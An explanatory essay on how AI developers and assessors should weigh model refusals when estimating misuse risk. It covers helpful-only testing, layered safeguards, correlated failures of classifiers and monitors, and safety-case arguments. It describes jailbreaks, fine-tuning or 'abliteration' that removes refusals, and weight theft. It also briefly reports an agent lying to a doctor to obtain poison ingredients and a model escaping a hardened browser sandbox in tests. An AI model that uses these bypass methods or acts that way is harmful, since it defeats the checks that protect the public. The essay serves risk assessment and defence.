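# Whether AI models' refusals should count when misuse risk is assessed

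## What a refusal is and why its weight is disputed

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from enormous amounts of text, and some of what they learn could help a person hurt others. A model that explains cell division to a school pupil may also be able to explain how to grow a pathogen. Developers therefore train their models to turn down certain requests, and many also run software around the model that blocks other requests. A refusal occurs when either the model or the system around it declines a request.

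Refusals matter because of misuse risk, which is the chance that people use a model to cause serious harm, weighted by how bad that harm would be. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. Misuse differs from misalignment, where a model acts against the intentions of its developers or users. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, gives the example of a model that obediently helps a malicious user. Such a model is dangerous even though it behaves as that user intends.

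Anyone who assesses misuse risk has to decide how much weight to give a model's refusals. Suppose a model could guide a chemist through making a nerve agent but refuses nearly every time it is asked. Some assessors would call it dangerous and others reasonably safe, and their judgment affects whether a developer releases it, to whom, and with what protections.

### What a model can do and what it will do

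Part of the disagreement comes from running two questions together. One is about capability: which dangerous tasks could the model complete if it tried its best at all of them? The other is about willingness: given this request, from this user, through this product, does the model try? ("Willingness" is shorthand for how often a model complies. It implies nothing about an inner life.)

A model's capability and its willingness to comply can vary independently. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) compared 32 models on biological risk and found essentially no correlation between a model's refusal rate and the predicted danger of the biological sequences it produced (ρ = −0.05). Capability strongly predicted that danger, even after controlling for refusals (partial rank correlation of 0.82). However, most of the models hardly ever refused, and those models ranged from 0% to 50.7% on the paper's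 risk measure. The study is therefore good evidence that assessors can infer little about danger from a low refusal rate, but rather weak evidence about the effect of a high one.

A commercial release shows the same split more cleanly. In September 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, released one model under two names. The two share identical weights, the numerical parameters that a model learns in training and that determine its answers. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the document that accompanied the release, Claude Fable 5.1 is for general use and has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of those safeguards for people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted. The underlying capability is the same, and what a user gets out of it depends on who the user is. (Anthropic describes Mythos in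 one passage as having no safeguards and elsewhere as having "more permissive" ones. The second description fits the test results better, since Mythos still refused malicious coding requests about as often as other recent Claude models.)

To separate refusals from inability, *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) counts a reply as a refusal if the model declines on safety grounds or without giving a reason. If the model only explains that it lacks the means to carry out the action, the paper records a capability limitation instead. The timing of a refusal also matters, at least for agents, which are models that carry out tasks by operating software themselves. The phone-operating agents in *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (2026) sometimes accepted a harmful task at the first step and refused partway through, so a test that looks only at the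 first reply will undercount refusals.

Some answers also fall between refusing and complying. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* starts with the example of a user who asks for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display. The user might be planning a celebration, doing homework or building a bomb. Requests like this are dual use, meaning the same answer can serve legitimate and harmful purposes. For GPT-5, OpenAI moved from training flat refusals towards training the model to be as helpful as its safety constraints allow, which for some questions means giving a partial answer. A test that records only "refused" or "complied" has no obvious category for partial answers.

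### Where a refusal comes from

*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes refusals trained into a model's weights from refusals that a separate system produces on the developer's servers. The rules on who may hold an account are a third layer, separate from both.

Refusal training is a model-level safeguard that teaches a model to decline certain requests. The developer shows the model examples of requests it should decline, or has people rate its answers and rewards the kind they prefer. The *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, treats the reliability of these methods as an open question.

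System-level safeguards operate outside the model. The most important is the classifier, a separate, smaller AI system that reads requests or answers and blocks dangerous ones. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude*, a classifier that detects a likely attempt to produce malware can trigger extra instructions that steer the model's reply, and in a narrow set of cases Anthropic stops the reply altogether.

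Account-level safeguards act on the customer. OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a page for developers who build on its models, explains that OpenAI sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk. An organisation whose requests repeatedly reach the high-risk levels gets an error and a warning email. If those requests continue past a set period, usually seven days, OpenAI cuts off its access to the model. Vetting does the opposite by opening up capabilities to approved customers, as with Mythos.

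These layers are easy to confuse from the outside. *RefusalBench* put identical biological research prompts to 19 leading models in May 2026 and recorded refusal rates from 0.1% to 94.6%. A model's provider predicted refusal far better than the provider's country did, and Anthropic's service was by far the most likely to refuse. But 99.8% of Anthropic's strict refusals carried the same safety-policy code, so the paper attributes them to the access route rather than the model's weights. A refusal rate measured this way describes the product, and someone who obtained only the weights might see a very different rate.

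How much of this a user can change depends on how the model is released. Users can reach a closed model only through its developer's or a partner's servers. Anyone can download, run and change the weights of an open-weight model.

| Safeguard | User of a closed model | Person running an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Model level: refusal training | Cannot edit the weights, but can try a jailbreak, or fine-tuning where the developer offers it | Can retrain the model or edit the weights directly |
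| System level: classifiers and filters | Cannot switch them off, but can try to word requests so that they miss | Can leave them out |
| Account level: warnings, bans, vetting | Cannot change the rules, but can try another account or a false identity | Needs no account |

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to answer requests it would normally refuse, for instance by splitting a harmful task into harmless-looking questions across separate conversations. A universal jailbreak works on most prohibited requests in a domain. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model. Developers and customers mostly use it to adapt a model to a particular job, but it can also remove refusals. Some companies let customers fine-tune closed models through their servers.

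Refusals are easier to get around when a model's weights are open. *Preventing AI Misuse*, an older post from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), noted that a user can often disable filters by changing a few lines of code. Removing refusal training takes more work, though perhaps not much more. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* describes "abliteration", in which a user finds the patterns in the weights that mark a request as harmful and cancels them. Free tools can do this in minutes for small models. Bengio and colleagues add that a developer cannot recall weights after release. They expect many users to lack the skill or motive to remove safeguards, so their concern is the highly motivated users.

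Test designers have to take a position on these questions before they measure anything. *Toward a safer future* (2026), by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, includes a safety index that tests closed models through their makers' own services and runs open-weight models locally with no classifiers. The firm's stated reason is to simulate how a motivated actor could use each. That seems a fair choice, but it means the index compares whole products with bare models.

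### One test with three scores

To measure capability without interference from refusals, developers use a helpful-only model, a version trained or altered so that it hardly ever refuses. Bowen and colleagues call this the pre-mitigation model and the version with safeguards the post-mitigation model. If a developer trains for helpfulness and refusal at the same time, it has to make the helpful-only version separately, so the pre-mitigation model is not always an earlier stage of the post-mitigation one.

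An invented example shows why the choice of version matters. A developer gives a released model 100 dangerous tasks. The model refuses 60 and solves 20 of the 40 it attempts. The helpful-only version of the same model solves 70 of the same 100 tasks.

The developer could count each refusal as a failure and report a score of 20% (20 out of 100). That figure measures how much an ordinary user gets by asking plainly and accepting any refusal.

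It could instead drop the refused tasks and report 50% (20 out of 40), which measures how well the model does on the tasks it agrees to attempt. But the model in effect chose those 40 tasks, so they are not a random sample and may be easier or harder than the rest.

The 70% from the helpful-only version applies to a third case, someone whom no refusal stops because they have stolen the weights, altered an open-weight copy or found a universal jailbreak that works every time.

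Comparing the two runs also shows how far off the 50% can be. The helpful-only version solved 70 tasks, and the released model attempted only 40, so it could have solved at least 30 of the 60 tasks it refused. If the helpful-only version solved only the same 20 of the 40 attempted tasks, then it solved 50 of the 60 refused ones, which is 83%, compared with 50% of the attempted ones.

Most real attackers will solve between 20% and 70% of the tasks. The example still assumes that the model could solve 50 of the tasks it refused. If an attacker's jailbreak gets past a share *q* of the refusals, picked at random, without making the answers worse, the attacker solves 20 + 50*q* tasks, or 45 if it gets past half the refusals. Much of the argument about refusals is about how large *q* is, for which attackers, and how much effort it takes to raise it.

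The choice of score matters because many developers set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which their own rules require stronger safeguards. If the invented developer's threshold were 60%, the released model would fall below it on either of the first two scores, but the helpful-only version would not. Real tests have the same problem. One of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models scored zero on a biology test because it refused. Anthropic found that refusals lowered Mythos 5.1's scores on several chemical and biological tests, so it used scores from an earlier helpful-only snapshot instead. Even that snapshot occasionally refused, so a figure like the 70% is an estimate, and better prompting might raise it.

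None of the three scores measures risk, however. An assessor also needs the uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the model than with the other tools available. If someone with textbooks and a search engine could already finish 65 of the 100 tasks, and the model's 70 include all of those, the uplift is five tasks. Uplift on written tasks may not carry over into practice. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts using a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. It also cites a laboratory trial with 153 participants, in which models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether participants completed the multistage work.

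An assessor may be trying to estimate residual risk, which is the risk left after safeguards are taken into account, or marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds to what is possible with existing models and tools. Bengio and colleagues warn that marginal risk can look small for each release while the total risk climbs.

People who assess misuse risk hold four main views about where refusals belong in these estimates:

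- Assessors should leave refusals out and judge a model by what it can do without them, which in the example means 70%.
- Assessors should count refusals as one safeguard among several, starting from the 70% and crediting each safeguard with the risk it removes.
- Assessors should measure willingness in its own right, so that the 60 refusals become a result to report and to compare between models.
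- A refusal cannot judge intent, so neither the 60 refusals nor the 40 attempts show whether the model turned away the right people.

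## The case for leaving refusals out of the assessment

Assessors who hold this view would score the invented model at 70%, the figure for its helpful-only version. They can accept that refusals turn away most people who ask, because they are concerned with the few who could cause a catastrophe and what those people could do once the refusals had failed.

### The worst-case argument

Bowen and colleagues list three ways attackers can get past a closed model's refusals: jailbreaks, fine-tuning through the developer's own service, and theft of the weights by a hacker or an employee. Fine-tuning services usually have moderation meant to catch harmful training data, but researchers have repeatedly got past it. In 2025 Google let customers fine-tune two of its Gemini 1.5 models with no restriction on the data. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), fine-tuning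 can accidentally weaken a model's safety training even when the datasets are harmless and widely used.

Removing a model's refusals would matter less if it also made the model less capable. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tested this on gpt-oss, the company's open-weight model, in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They gave it extra training that rewarded compliance with unsafe requests until it refused almost none of them, and its scores on general benchmarks did not fall. At least for that model, an attacker would not have had to give up capability to remove the refusals.

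Even if no attack gets past a model's refusals in testing, some may succeed after release, when users can make far more attempts than testers did. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) compares a rare jailbreak to a brake cable that snaps too rarely to fail in testing but does fail once enough cars are on the road. Suppose testers try 10,000 independent attacks and none succeeds. At the usual 95% confidence level, they can conclude only that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 such attacks would work. If users then make a million similar attempts, as many as 300 could get through. The success rate of real attackers is even harder to bound, because they adapt to what they see and share what works. For this reason, Bowen and colleagues treat any test run with the safeguards on as a lower bound on the harm an attacker could do.

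An uncertain failure rate would be tolerable if failures were easy to correct. For a closed model they sometimes are, because the developer can patch a jailbreak or withdraw the model. The developer of a model with public weights can do neither, and a repaired version helps only if the people running the old one switch to it. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Safety case template for frontier AI* that the developer of an open-weight model may need to look further ahead before release. Some harms are also permanent however the attacker got access. If someone has released a pathogen, closing their account does not undo the release.

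In the formula for the invented model, an attacker solves 20 + 50*q* tasks, where *q* is the share of refusals the attacker gets past. The assessor does not know *q*, cannot measure its upper limit, and might not be able to correct an underestimate in time, so the assessor should set *q* to 1 and use the unrestricted figure of 70 tasks. Wallace and colleagues took this approach when they needed a closed model for comparison. They used a helpful-only version of OpenAI's o3 to represent the most an attacker could get from o3 by jailbreaking it or splitting up harmful requests.

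How reasonable this is depends on the model and the harm. For an open-weight model, *q* = 1 is close to accurate for a competent attacker. For a closed model it is deliberately pessimistic, and is justified only when the harm is severe and hard to reverse. If a fraud ring finds a jailbreak, the developer can notice and shut the ring out, so an assessor who treated every refusal as worthless would exaggerate that risk.

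### Incentives and the security of the weights

If assessors gave full credit for refusals, the developer of the invented model could train it to refuse 95 of the 100 tasks. Its plain score would drop to 5% at most, far below a threshold of 60%, while the helpful-only version would still solve 70 of them. The developer would have improved the model's rating without changing what a thief could do with the weights. The easiest way to do this would be to train the model to refuse the kinds of question that appear in dangerous-capability tests.

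Refusal training changes whether a model answers but leaves most of its knowledge in place. The released gpt-oss scored zero on a biology test because it refused to answer. After Wallace and colleagues removed its refusals and trained it further on biology, it scored above the human expert baseline on the same test, though part of that gain came from the biology training. OpenAI disclosed why the original score was zero, but if assessments credited refusals, a developer could present the same score as evidence of safety. Wallace and colleagues criticise the developers of earlier open-weight models, including Google's Gemma, for estimating harm from the refusal rates of the released versions.

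A developer can also use the unrestricted figure to decide how well to guard the weights. Someone who steals them bypasses the classifiers and can train the refusals away, so the released model's refusal rate has little bearing on how bad a theft would be. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level of cyber capability in the company's rules. It tightened its protection and encryption of the weights, restricted network access, and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet the new requirements. It took these steps partly because it worried that Astra might act without authorisation, and none of them depended on how Astra would answer a customer.

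Security may not stop the strongest attackers from stealing a model's weights. Anthropic (2026), in the post introducing version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, cites a report by the research organisation RAND on the security needed to stop top-priority operations by the most capable hacking institutions. RAND described that standard as "currently not possible". If RAND is right, an assessor worried about those institutions has reason to use the unrestricted figure, because it describes what they would have after stealing the weights.

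However, a developer that keeps the helpful-only version it used for testing has created something even more useful to steal. Bowen and colleagues single out developers that keep such weights for research as especially exposed.

### The inability argument

If the unrestricted model cannot do the harm, nobody needs to ask whether it would refuse. Clymer and colleagues call this an inability argument. They propose it as one way to build a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. A developer who relies on it has to establish that:

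- testers have listed the ways people could cause the harm with the model if every restriction were gone;
- the testers have chosen safe stand-in tasks that a model would have to manage before it could help with any of those plans;
- the model fails the stand-in tasks even after further training on them;
- the further training brings out whatever ability the model has;
- the model will stay incapable for as long as people use it, including after they modify it;
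- the testers are about as good at finding dangerous uses as the people who would try them.

For a biological weapon, the stand-in task might be a set of questions about weapons development, with a passing score of half correct. Goemans and colleagues apply the argument to cyberattacks, starting with the easiest route to harm. In one of their scenarios, a model lets a person without technical expertise find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could. If the model cannot provide that much help, it probably cannot help with harder attacks.

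Goemans and colleagues describe inability as the simplest and best understood argument for safety, and they observed in 2024 that developers largely relied on it, openly or implicitly. It is appealing because it still holds if the model is jailbroken, stolen or openly released. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also uses inability in its sample safety case, but only as an illustration, and does not claim that such a case would be sound.

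OpenAI made something close to an inability argument for gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues played the role of an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, and altered gpt-oss with OpenAI's most effective training methods. On the company's own biology tests, the altered model beat o3 by one point on one and did worse on the others. On tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, the two performed about equally. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its High threshold, and the results contributed to its decision to publish the weights. The inference is indirect, since it relies on the earlier judgment of o3, but it does not use gpt-oss's refusals.

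The weakest premise is that training brings out all of a model's ability. Defenders of worst-case assessment say no test can rule out a jailbreak, but by the same reasoning, no test can rule out a better prompt, tool or training method. Clymer and colleagues accept this and ask for a margin of safety, in which the developer also tests easier versions of each task. The argument is convincing only if the model fails at versions much easier than the dangerous one. Narrowly failing the full task is poor evidence that a model lacks the ability, particularly for an open-weight model that people will go on improving for years.

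### What inability can no longer show

Clymer and colleagues judged that evidence of a model lacking dangerous abilities can give strong confidence, but that it would stop working as models improved. They reasoned that a model able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some dangerous abilities. By 2026 developers had reached that limit in biology and cybersecurity.

In biology, the argument that the risk was low failed before anyone had shown that the models were dangerous. Anthropic reported in February that its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer make that argument strongly. It did not think the passes were strong evidence that the risk was high either. It had supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models are available by the time such trials end.

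In cybersecurity the evidence was less ambiguous. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) announced that Astra had met the Critical threshold. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In expert-led tests, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer underneath, and combined several flaws in an operating system to go from ordinary user to full control. Those results rule out an inability argument for that kind of harm.

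OpenAI released the model two days later, as GPT-6 Astra, because it judged that the safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk. Those safeguards include trained refusals, classifiers and monitoring. OpenAI also trained the model to refuse more broadly for users flagged as high risk (*Safety overview*, 2026). Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. An assessment that leaves refusals out would count Astra's greater ability to carry out attacks but not this improvement.

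Developers can still argue that a model is unable to cause harms that are further off. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as able to help someone with a basic technical background produce a known chemical or biological weapon, and credits its safeguards with keeping the catastrophic risk "low, but still not negligible". For novel weapons, it still argues from inability. It concluded that the model could not replace scarce world-leading experts because it rarely had original ideas, showed poor strategic judgment and made mistakes that only an expert would catch. Anthropic is somewhat uncertain about this conclusion and applied extra restrictions on dual-use biology anyway.

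According to Anthropic's system card, the company may also spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed a threshold when the mitigations for that threshold are already in place. This saves effort, but if the mitigations later failed, outsiders would know less precisely what the model could do without them.

### Objections

An assessor who looks only at unrestricted capability gives the same rating to a developer that spent months on safeguards and to one that did nothing. A developer might then decide that safeguards are not worth the expense, so incentives can also be a reason to count refusals. Supporters of leaving refusals out can reply that the rating measures a hazard, and that rules can require developers to build stronger protections when the rating is higher. Anthropic's experience gives this some support, although the evidence is its own account. Under its earlier policy,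 a dangerous capability level triggered stricter safeguards, and Anthropic says this pushed it to build better classifiers against chemical and biological misuse. But someone still has to decide whether the safeguards meet the requirement, and refusals have to count for something at that later stage.

The view may also overstate risk, since few attackers are as capable as it assumes. According to *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, there is limited evidence that generative AI significantly improves terrorists' operational ability, and many of the feared threats come from speculative worst cases. In a study of the Islamic State for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, Broekaret and Clarke find that AI makes the worst scenarios more severe but makes likelier ones, such as propaganda, only moderately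 more severe.

Defenders of the worst case can accept almost all of this. They want to estimate the risk of a rare catastrophe, which Broekaret and Clarke think AI does make worse. Past terrorist use is also a poor guide to models that have only recently crossed dangerous thresholds. In *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, Casper, Kamachee and colleagues (2026) note that AI developers and government institutes now treat a major attack of this kind as credible. This shows that the people who test the models are concerned, but it is little evidence of how likely an attack is. The objection therefore works against anyone who reads the unrestricted figure as a forecast, but it is weaker against someone who uses the figure as an upper limit and estimates the number and skill of attackers separately.

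The hardest objection concerns closed models. Bowen and colleagues consider two cases of a model with dangerous capabilities. If the model refuses consistently under attack, it may be safe to offer through the developer's servers with suitable restrictions, although not to publish. If it complies with dangerous requests, the developer must strengthen its protections before deploying it in any form. The unrestricted score is the same in both cases, so it is enough to rule out publishing the weights but not to decide whether to offer the model as a service. So although Bowen and colleagues supply much of the worst-case argument, they want developers to report results both with and without safeguards.

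A strict defender could answer that a developer should not offer such a model until it can show that its protections hold against a determined attacker. Clymer and colleagues describe how a developer might show this with a control argument. The developer secures the weights, assumes that some users will pursue their best available strategy for causing harm, and has testers act as those users and try to beat the restrictions. This can justify counting a classifier as a protection. It is harder to justify counting trained refusals, because Clymer and colleagues treat a model's own resistance to jailbreaks as a form of trustworthiness, and they think a cautious case for the trustworthiness of advanced systems will probably need fundamental research advances.

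## The case for counting refusals as one safeguard among several

Developers already sell access to models that would be dangerous without safeguards. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI judged Astra's protections good enough for a planned release, although the model had met the company's Critical threshold for cyberattacks. An assessor who looks only at Astra's unrestricted ability learns how bad a failure of those protections would be, but not how likely a failure is.

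People who hold the layered view want to measure a model twice, once without its safeguards and once with them. The gap between the two results is the most the safeguards could be worth. For the invented model, the gap is 50 tasks, since the unrestricted version solves 70 and the released one solves 20 for a person who asks plainly. The credit an assessor should give the safeguards depends on how much of the gap remains after skilled testers have tried to get past them.

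### Four combinations of capability and refusal

Bowen and colleagues, all four of them at the research organisation FAR.AI, set out this approach in March 2025. They ask whether the unrestricted model has dangerous capabilities and whether the released model reliably refuses dangerous requests. The answers give four combinations:

| Unrestricted model | Released model | Offer it as a closed service? | Publish the weights? |
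|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Refuses reliably | Probably safe | Probably safe |
| Harmless | Often complies | May be safe, but the next model will need better safeguards | May be safe, with the same warning |
| Dangerous | Refuses reliably | May be safe with restrictions | No |
| Dangerous | Often complies | Not until the safeguards are stronger | No |

The last column depends only on capability, so refusals change the decision only for a dangerous model that the developer offers as a closed service. Even then, Bowen and colleagues want strong security against theft of the weights, and highly reliable safeguards before the developer lets customers fine-tune the model.

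A harmless model's inability to do damage already makes the safety case for it, but Bowen and colleagues argue that testing its refusals also helps the developer prepare, because weak refusals are a warning about the next model. The pace of 2026 supports their argument. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cyber capability in February and placed Astra at Critical about seven months later, which would have been little time to discover that its models' refusals did not work.

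### The chemistry test and its successors

When Bowen and colleagues wrote, few developers published test results both with and without safeguards. OpenAI had done so for o1. Google had reported only results with safeguards on for Gemini 1.5, and Anthropic had tested a "low-refusal" version of Claude without reporting how the released version performed.

To show what the comparison could reveal, they ran a small case study on four models of the time. As outsiders, they had no access to the unrestricted versions, so they estimated capability with about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions. These questions test knowledge relevant to weapons but look harmless enough that the models almost never refused. They then had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended requests, closer to what someone making a chemical weapon might ask, and kept the 39 that a classifier labelled unsafe.

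GPT-4o complied with about 50% of the 39 requests, while OpenAI's o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro complied with 10 to 15%. On the multiple-choice questions, GPT-4o and o1 scored 70 to 75%, Claude 55% and Gemini 45%. If a score of 60% counts as dangerous, GPT-4o needed stronger safeguards before any release, o1 could be offered as a closed service, and Claude and Gemini might have been safe even with public weights. If the threshold is 80%, none of the four counts as dangerous, and o1 also becomes a candidate for release with public weights. The assessment of o1 therefore depends on the threshold, and the case study does not establish which one is right.

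The refusal figures are also rough. A compliance rate of 10 to 15% means four to six requests out of 39, and five out of 39 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 6% to 27%. More importantly, the case study used plain requests and did not measure how the models would respond to jailbreaks, although Bowen and colleagues recommend that developers test this too. They describe the results as an illustration, not a safety assessment.

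Developers can now do much better, since they can test their own unrestricted models and pay people to attack the released ones. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tested the classifiers guarding Claude Sonnet 4.5. Testers looked for a universal jailbreak that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted as harmful if it met at least half as many of the grading criteria as the answer from a model without safeguards, so each test measured performance both with and without safeguards. In about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts, the testers found one attack that worked on more than five of the eight questions and none that worked on all eight.

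OpenAI's published evidence on Astra also covers both capability and refusals, but the two results are harder to combine. OpenAI measured how well the model develops exploits with the access given to vetted defenders, and how often it refuses on a separate set of jailbreak requests. Because the tasks differ, nobody can subtract one result from the other to find how much help with exploit development an attacker would still get.

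### Residual risk as a score

An assessor who credits safeguards is estimating residual risk. For the invented model, an attacker who gets past a share *q* of the refusals solves 20 + 50*q* tasks, so the credit for safeguards against that attacker is 50(1 − *q*) tasks. If the best jailbreak the testers can find gets past one refusal in ten, an attacker who uses it solves 25 tasks and the credit is 45. The credit is zero against someone who has stolen the weights and trained the refusals away.

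A single figure for the model would hide this difference. Suppose that 1,000 people want to build a weapon that requires solving 60 of the 100 tasks. Of these people, 950 ask plainly and solve 20 tasks, 49 use the jailbreak and solve 25, and one gets past every refusal and solves 70. Without safeguards, all 1,000 could build the weapon, and with them only one can. An assessor who ignores refusals reports 70 tasks with or without safeguards. An assessor who averages over everyone reports about 20, and misses the one person who can build the weapon. A useful estimate of residual risk has to include how many people get through and what they can do afterwards. Testing the model shows what they can do, but how many get through also depends on who the attackers are.

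OpenAI's rules broadly follow this pattern. As *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes them, a Safeguards Report lists the ways a release could lead to severe harm, matches each with the safeguards against it, and assesses the remaining risk. An internal group then decides whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" that risk. This decision is a judgment, so two groups could disagree about the same report.

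### What the layers add up to

When no single protection is reliable enough, engineers combine several, an approach called defence in depth. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) applies this idea to methods for aligning AI with human aims. In one of its examples, the chance that every method fails is one in ten billion, assuming the methods fail independently.

The assumption of independence matters just as much for misuse. Suppose three layers each miss 5% of dangerous requests. If their failures are independent, all three miss 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.0125%, which is 125 requests in a million. If the same disguise fools all three layers, as many as 5% get through, or 50,000 in a million, and two of the layers add nothing. An attacker who can keep trying new requests would need about 8,000 attempts on average in the first case and about 20 in the second. Banning accounts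 after a few dozen flagged attempts would therefore help a great deal in the first case but rather little in the second.

Most real systems will be somewhere in between. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula for two layers that see the same requests. If the layers miss shares *p*₁ and *p*₂, the share that gets past both is:

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

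Here *ρ* is the correlation between the two layers' failures, which is 0 when the failures are unrelated and 1 when they always coincide. If each layer misses 5% of requests, both miss 0.25% at a correlation of 0, 0.73% at 0.1, and 2.6% at 0.5. Even a weak correlation nearly triples the share of requests that get through. But at 0.5 the second layer still stops almost half of what the first one misses, so ignoring correlated layers would also be a mistake.

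### Whether the layers fail independently

The evidence so far suggests that similar safeguards tend to fail together more than different kinds do. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested checks that approve or block an AI agent's actions before they run. On 560 actions that the checks should have blocked, two AI judges each missed 10.5%. Both missed the same 5.2% of actions, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. A filter that matches text against fixed rules missed 13.4%. The filter and one of the judges together missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected from independent errors. Judges from different companies were not clearly more independent than judges from the same company.

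Yang also added extra rules that cut the filter's own miss rate by a fifth. The rules caught nothing that a panel of three judges would have let through, so they did not improve the combined system, and an assessor would have been wrong to credit the filter for its better score.

This result has limits. Nobody was adapting their attacks to the checks, and an attacker who knew the rules could write an action that matches none of them. The filter missed 53% of a set of cloud-computing actions that the rules did not target. Yang's formal test detected no correlation between the filter and the judges, but this does not establish that they are independent.

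Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic found a similar pattern when they compared ordinary classifiers, which read the conversation, with a probe, a very simple classifier that reads the protected model's internal activity. The probe's judgments correlated less with an ordinary classifier's than two ordinary classifiers' judgments did with each other. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers. The tests used a fixed set of old jailbreaks, so they show how the errors overlap on past attacks but not how well an attack designed to beat both would work.

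Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around two older open-weight models and ran automated attacks on each safeguard alone and on combinations. On the more easily jailbroken model, the six weaker safeguards each let through roughly 65% to 79% of harmful requests when used alone. Together they let through 57%, only seven or eight points lower than the best of them alone. Multiplying the individual rates would have predicted between 10% and 20%, and even a more careful estimate, which counted only the requests that had beaten every safeguard separately, predicted 47%.

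Most of the overlap on that model came from the requests. Some kinds of harmful request were easy to get answered whichever safeguard was used, and when Alotaibi and Ahmed controlled for this, 71% of the correlation disappeared. On the second model, which refused more readily, 34% did. They found no pair of safeguards that clearly shared a weakness beyond this. If that holds more widely, refusal training may matter more than its own miss rate suggests, since a model that is hard to persuade makes an attacker's work harder whatever other safeguards are in place.

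Refusals and filters can also catch the same requests, and an assessor should not credit both for blocking them. On the model that refused more readily, one probe blocked 514 of 800 attack prompts (64%), but attackers did almost as well with the probe as without it, because most of the prompts it blocked would have failed anyway.

The seven safeguards together also refused 83% of a set of harmless requests, compared with 8% for the first model alone.

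None of these studies measured the overlap that matters most, between a current frontier model's trained refusals and the classifiers around it. Until somebody does, an assessor should not multiply the miss rates of separate layers. It is safer to credit the strongest layer with what it stops under attack, and the others only with what testers have shown they add.

### Tests that miss the best attack

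If tests with the safeguards on give only a lower bound on harm, each test also gives an upper bound on the credit the safeguards deserve, and the right amount of credit may be much lower.

Tests of the unrestricted model can miss things too, so Bowen and colleagues would treat both results as lower bounds and ask policymakers to keep a margin of safety. Assessors can also measure how much effort an attack takes, rather than whether one exists. The one serious vulnerability in Anthropic's test took 30 hours to find. *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, recommends estimating this effort, and *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) shows how a developer could use such estimates to assess risk.

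But hours of testing are reassuring only if the testers try different kinds of attack. The strongest safeguard that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested was a classifier called a guard model. It let through 3% against an attack that shuffled stock sentences around the request, and 19% against one in which another AI model rewrote the request until it looked innocent. The second attack tried a median of 24 prompts per request, compared with 720 for the first. An assessor who saw only the longer test would have underestimated the second attack's success rate about sixfold.

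This objection limits how far an assessor can extend the credit, but it doesn't justify setting the credit to zero for every attacker. A guard model that stops the better attack 81% of the time is still a serious obstacle to someone with little skill and a few evenings. It gives little assurance against a well-funded group, whose methods the testers may never have tried.

### Credit that outlasts the safeguard

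An assessor tests one version of a safeguard on one date, and attackers keep working afterwards. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* warns that safeguards robust enough at release may become inadequate as new jailbreaks develop. A developer has little reason to announce that this has happened, since no longer counting the safeguard in a risk assessment could mean restricting a product that customers already pay for.

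Safeguards can also weaken when no attacker is involved. Yang had two versions of Claude Sonnet judge the same actions. Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 of the 560 dangerous actions, and its successor, Sonnet 5, missed 95. Sonnet 5 also raised far fewer false alarms, flagging 4 of 379 harmless actions compared with 76 for Sonnet 4.6, so an operator might reasonably have preferred it. But an operator who upgraded and kept relying on the old miss rate would have underestimated the share of dangerous actions missed by a factor of more than four. Operators may not know that the model has changed. For another judge, the provider answered 50 of 112 batches with a different version from the one Yang had requested, and in 36 of those the only sign was one field in the log.

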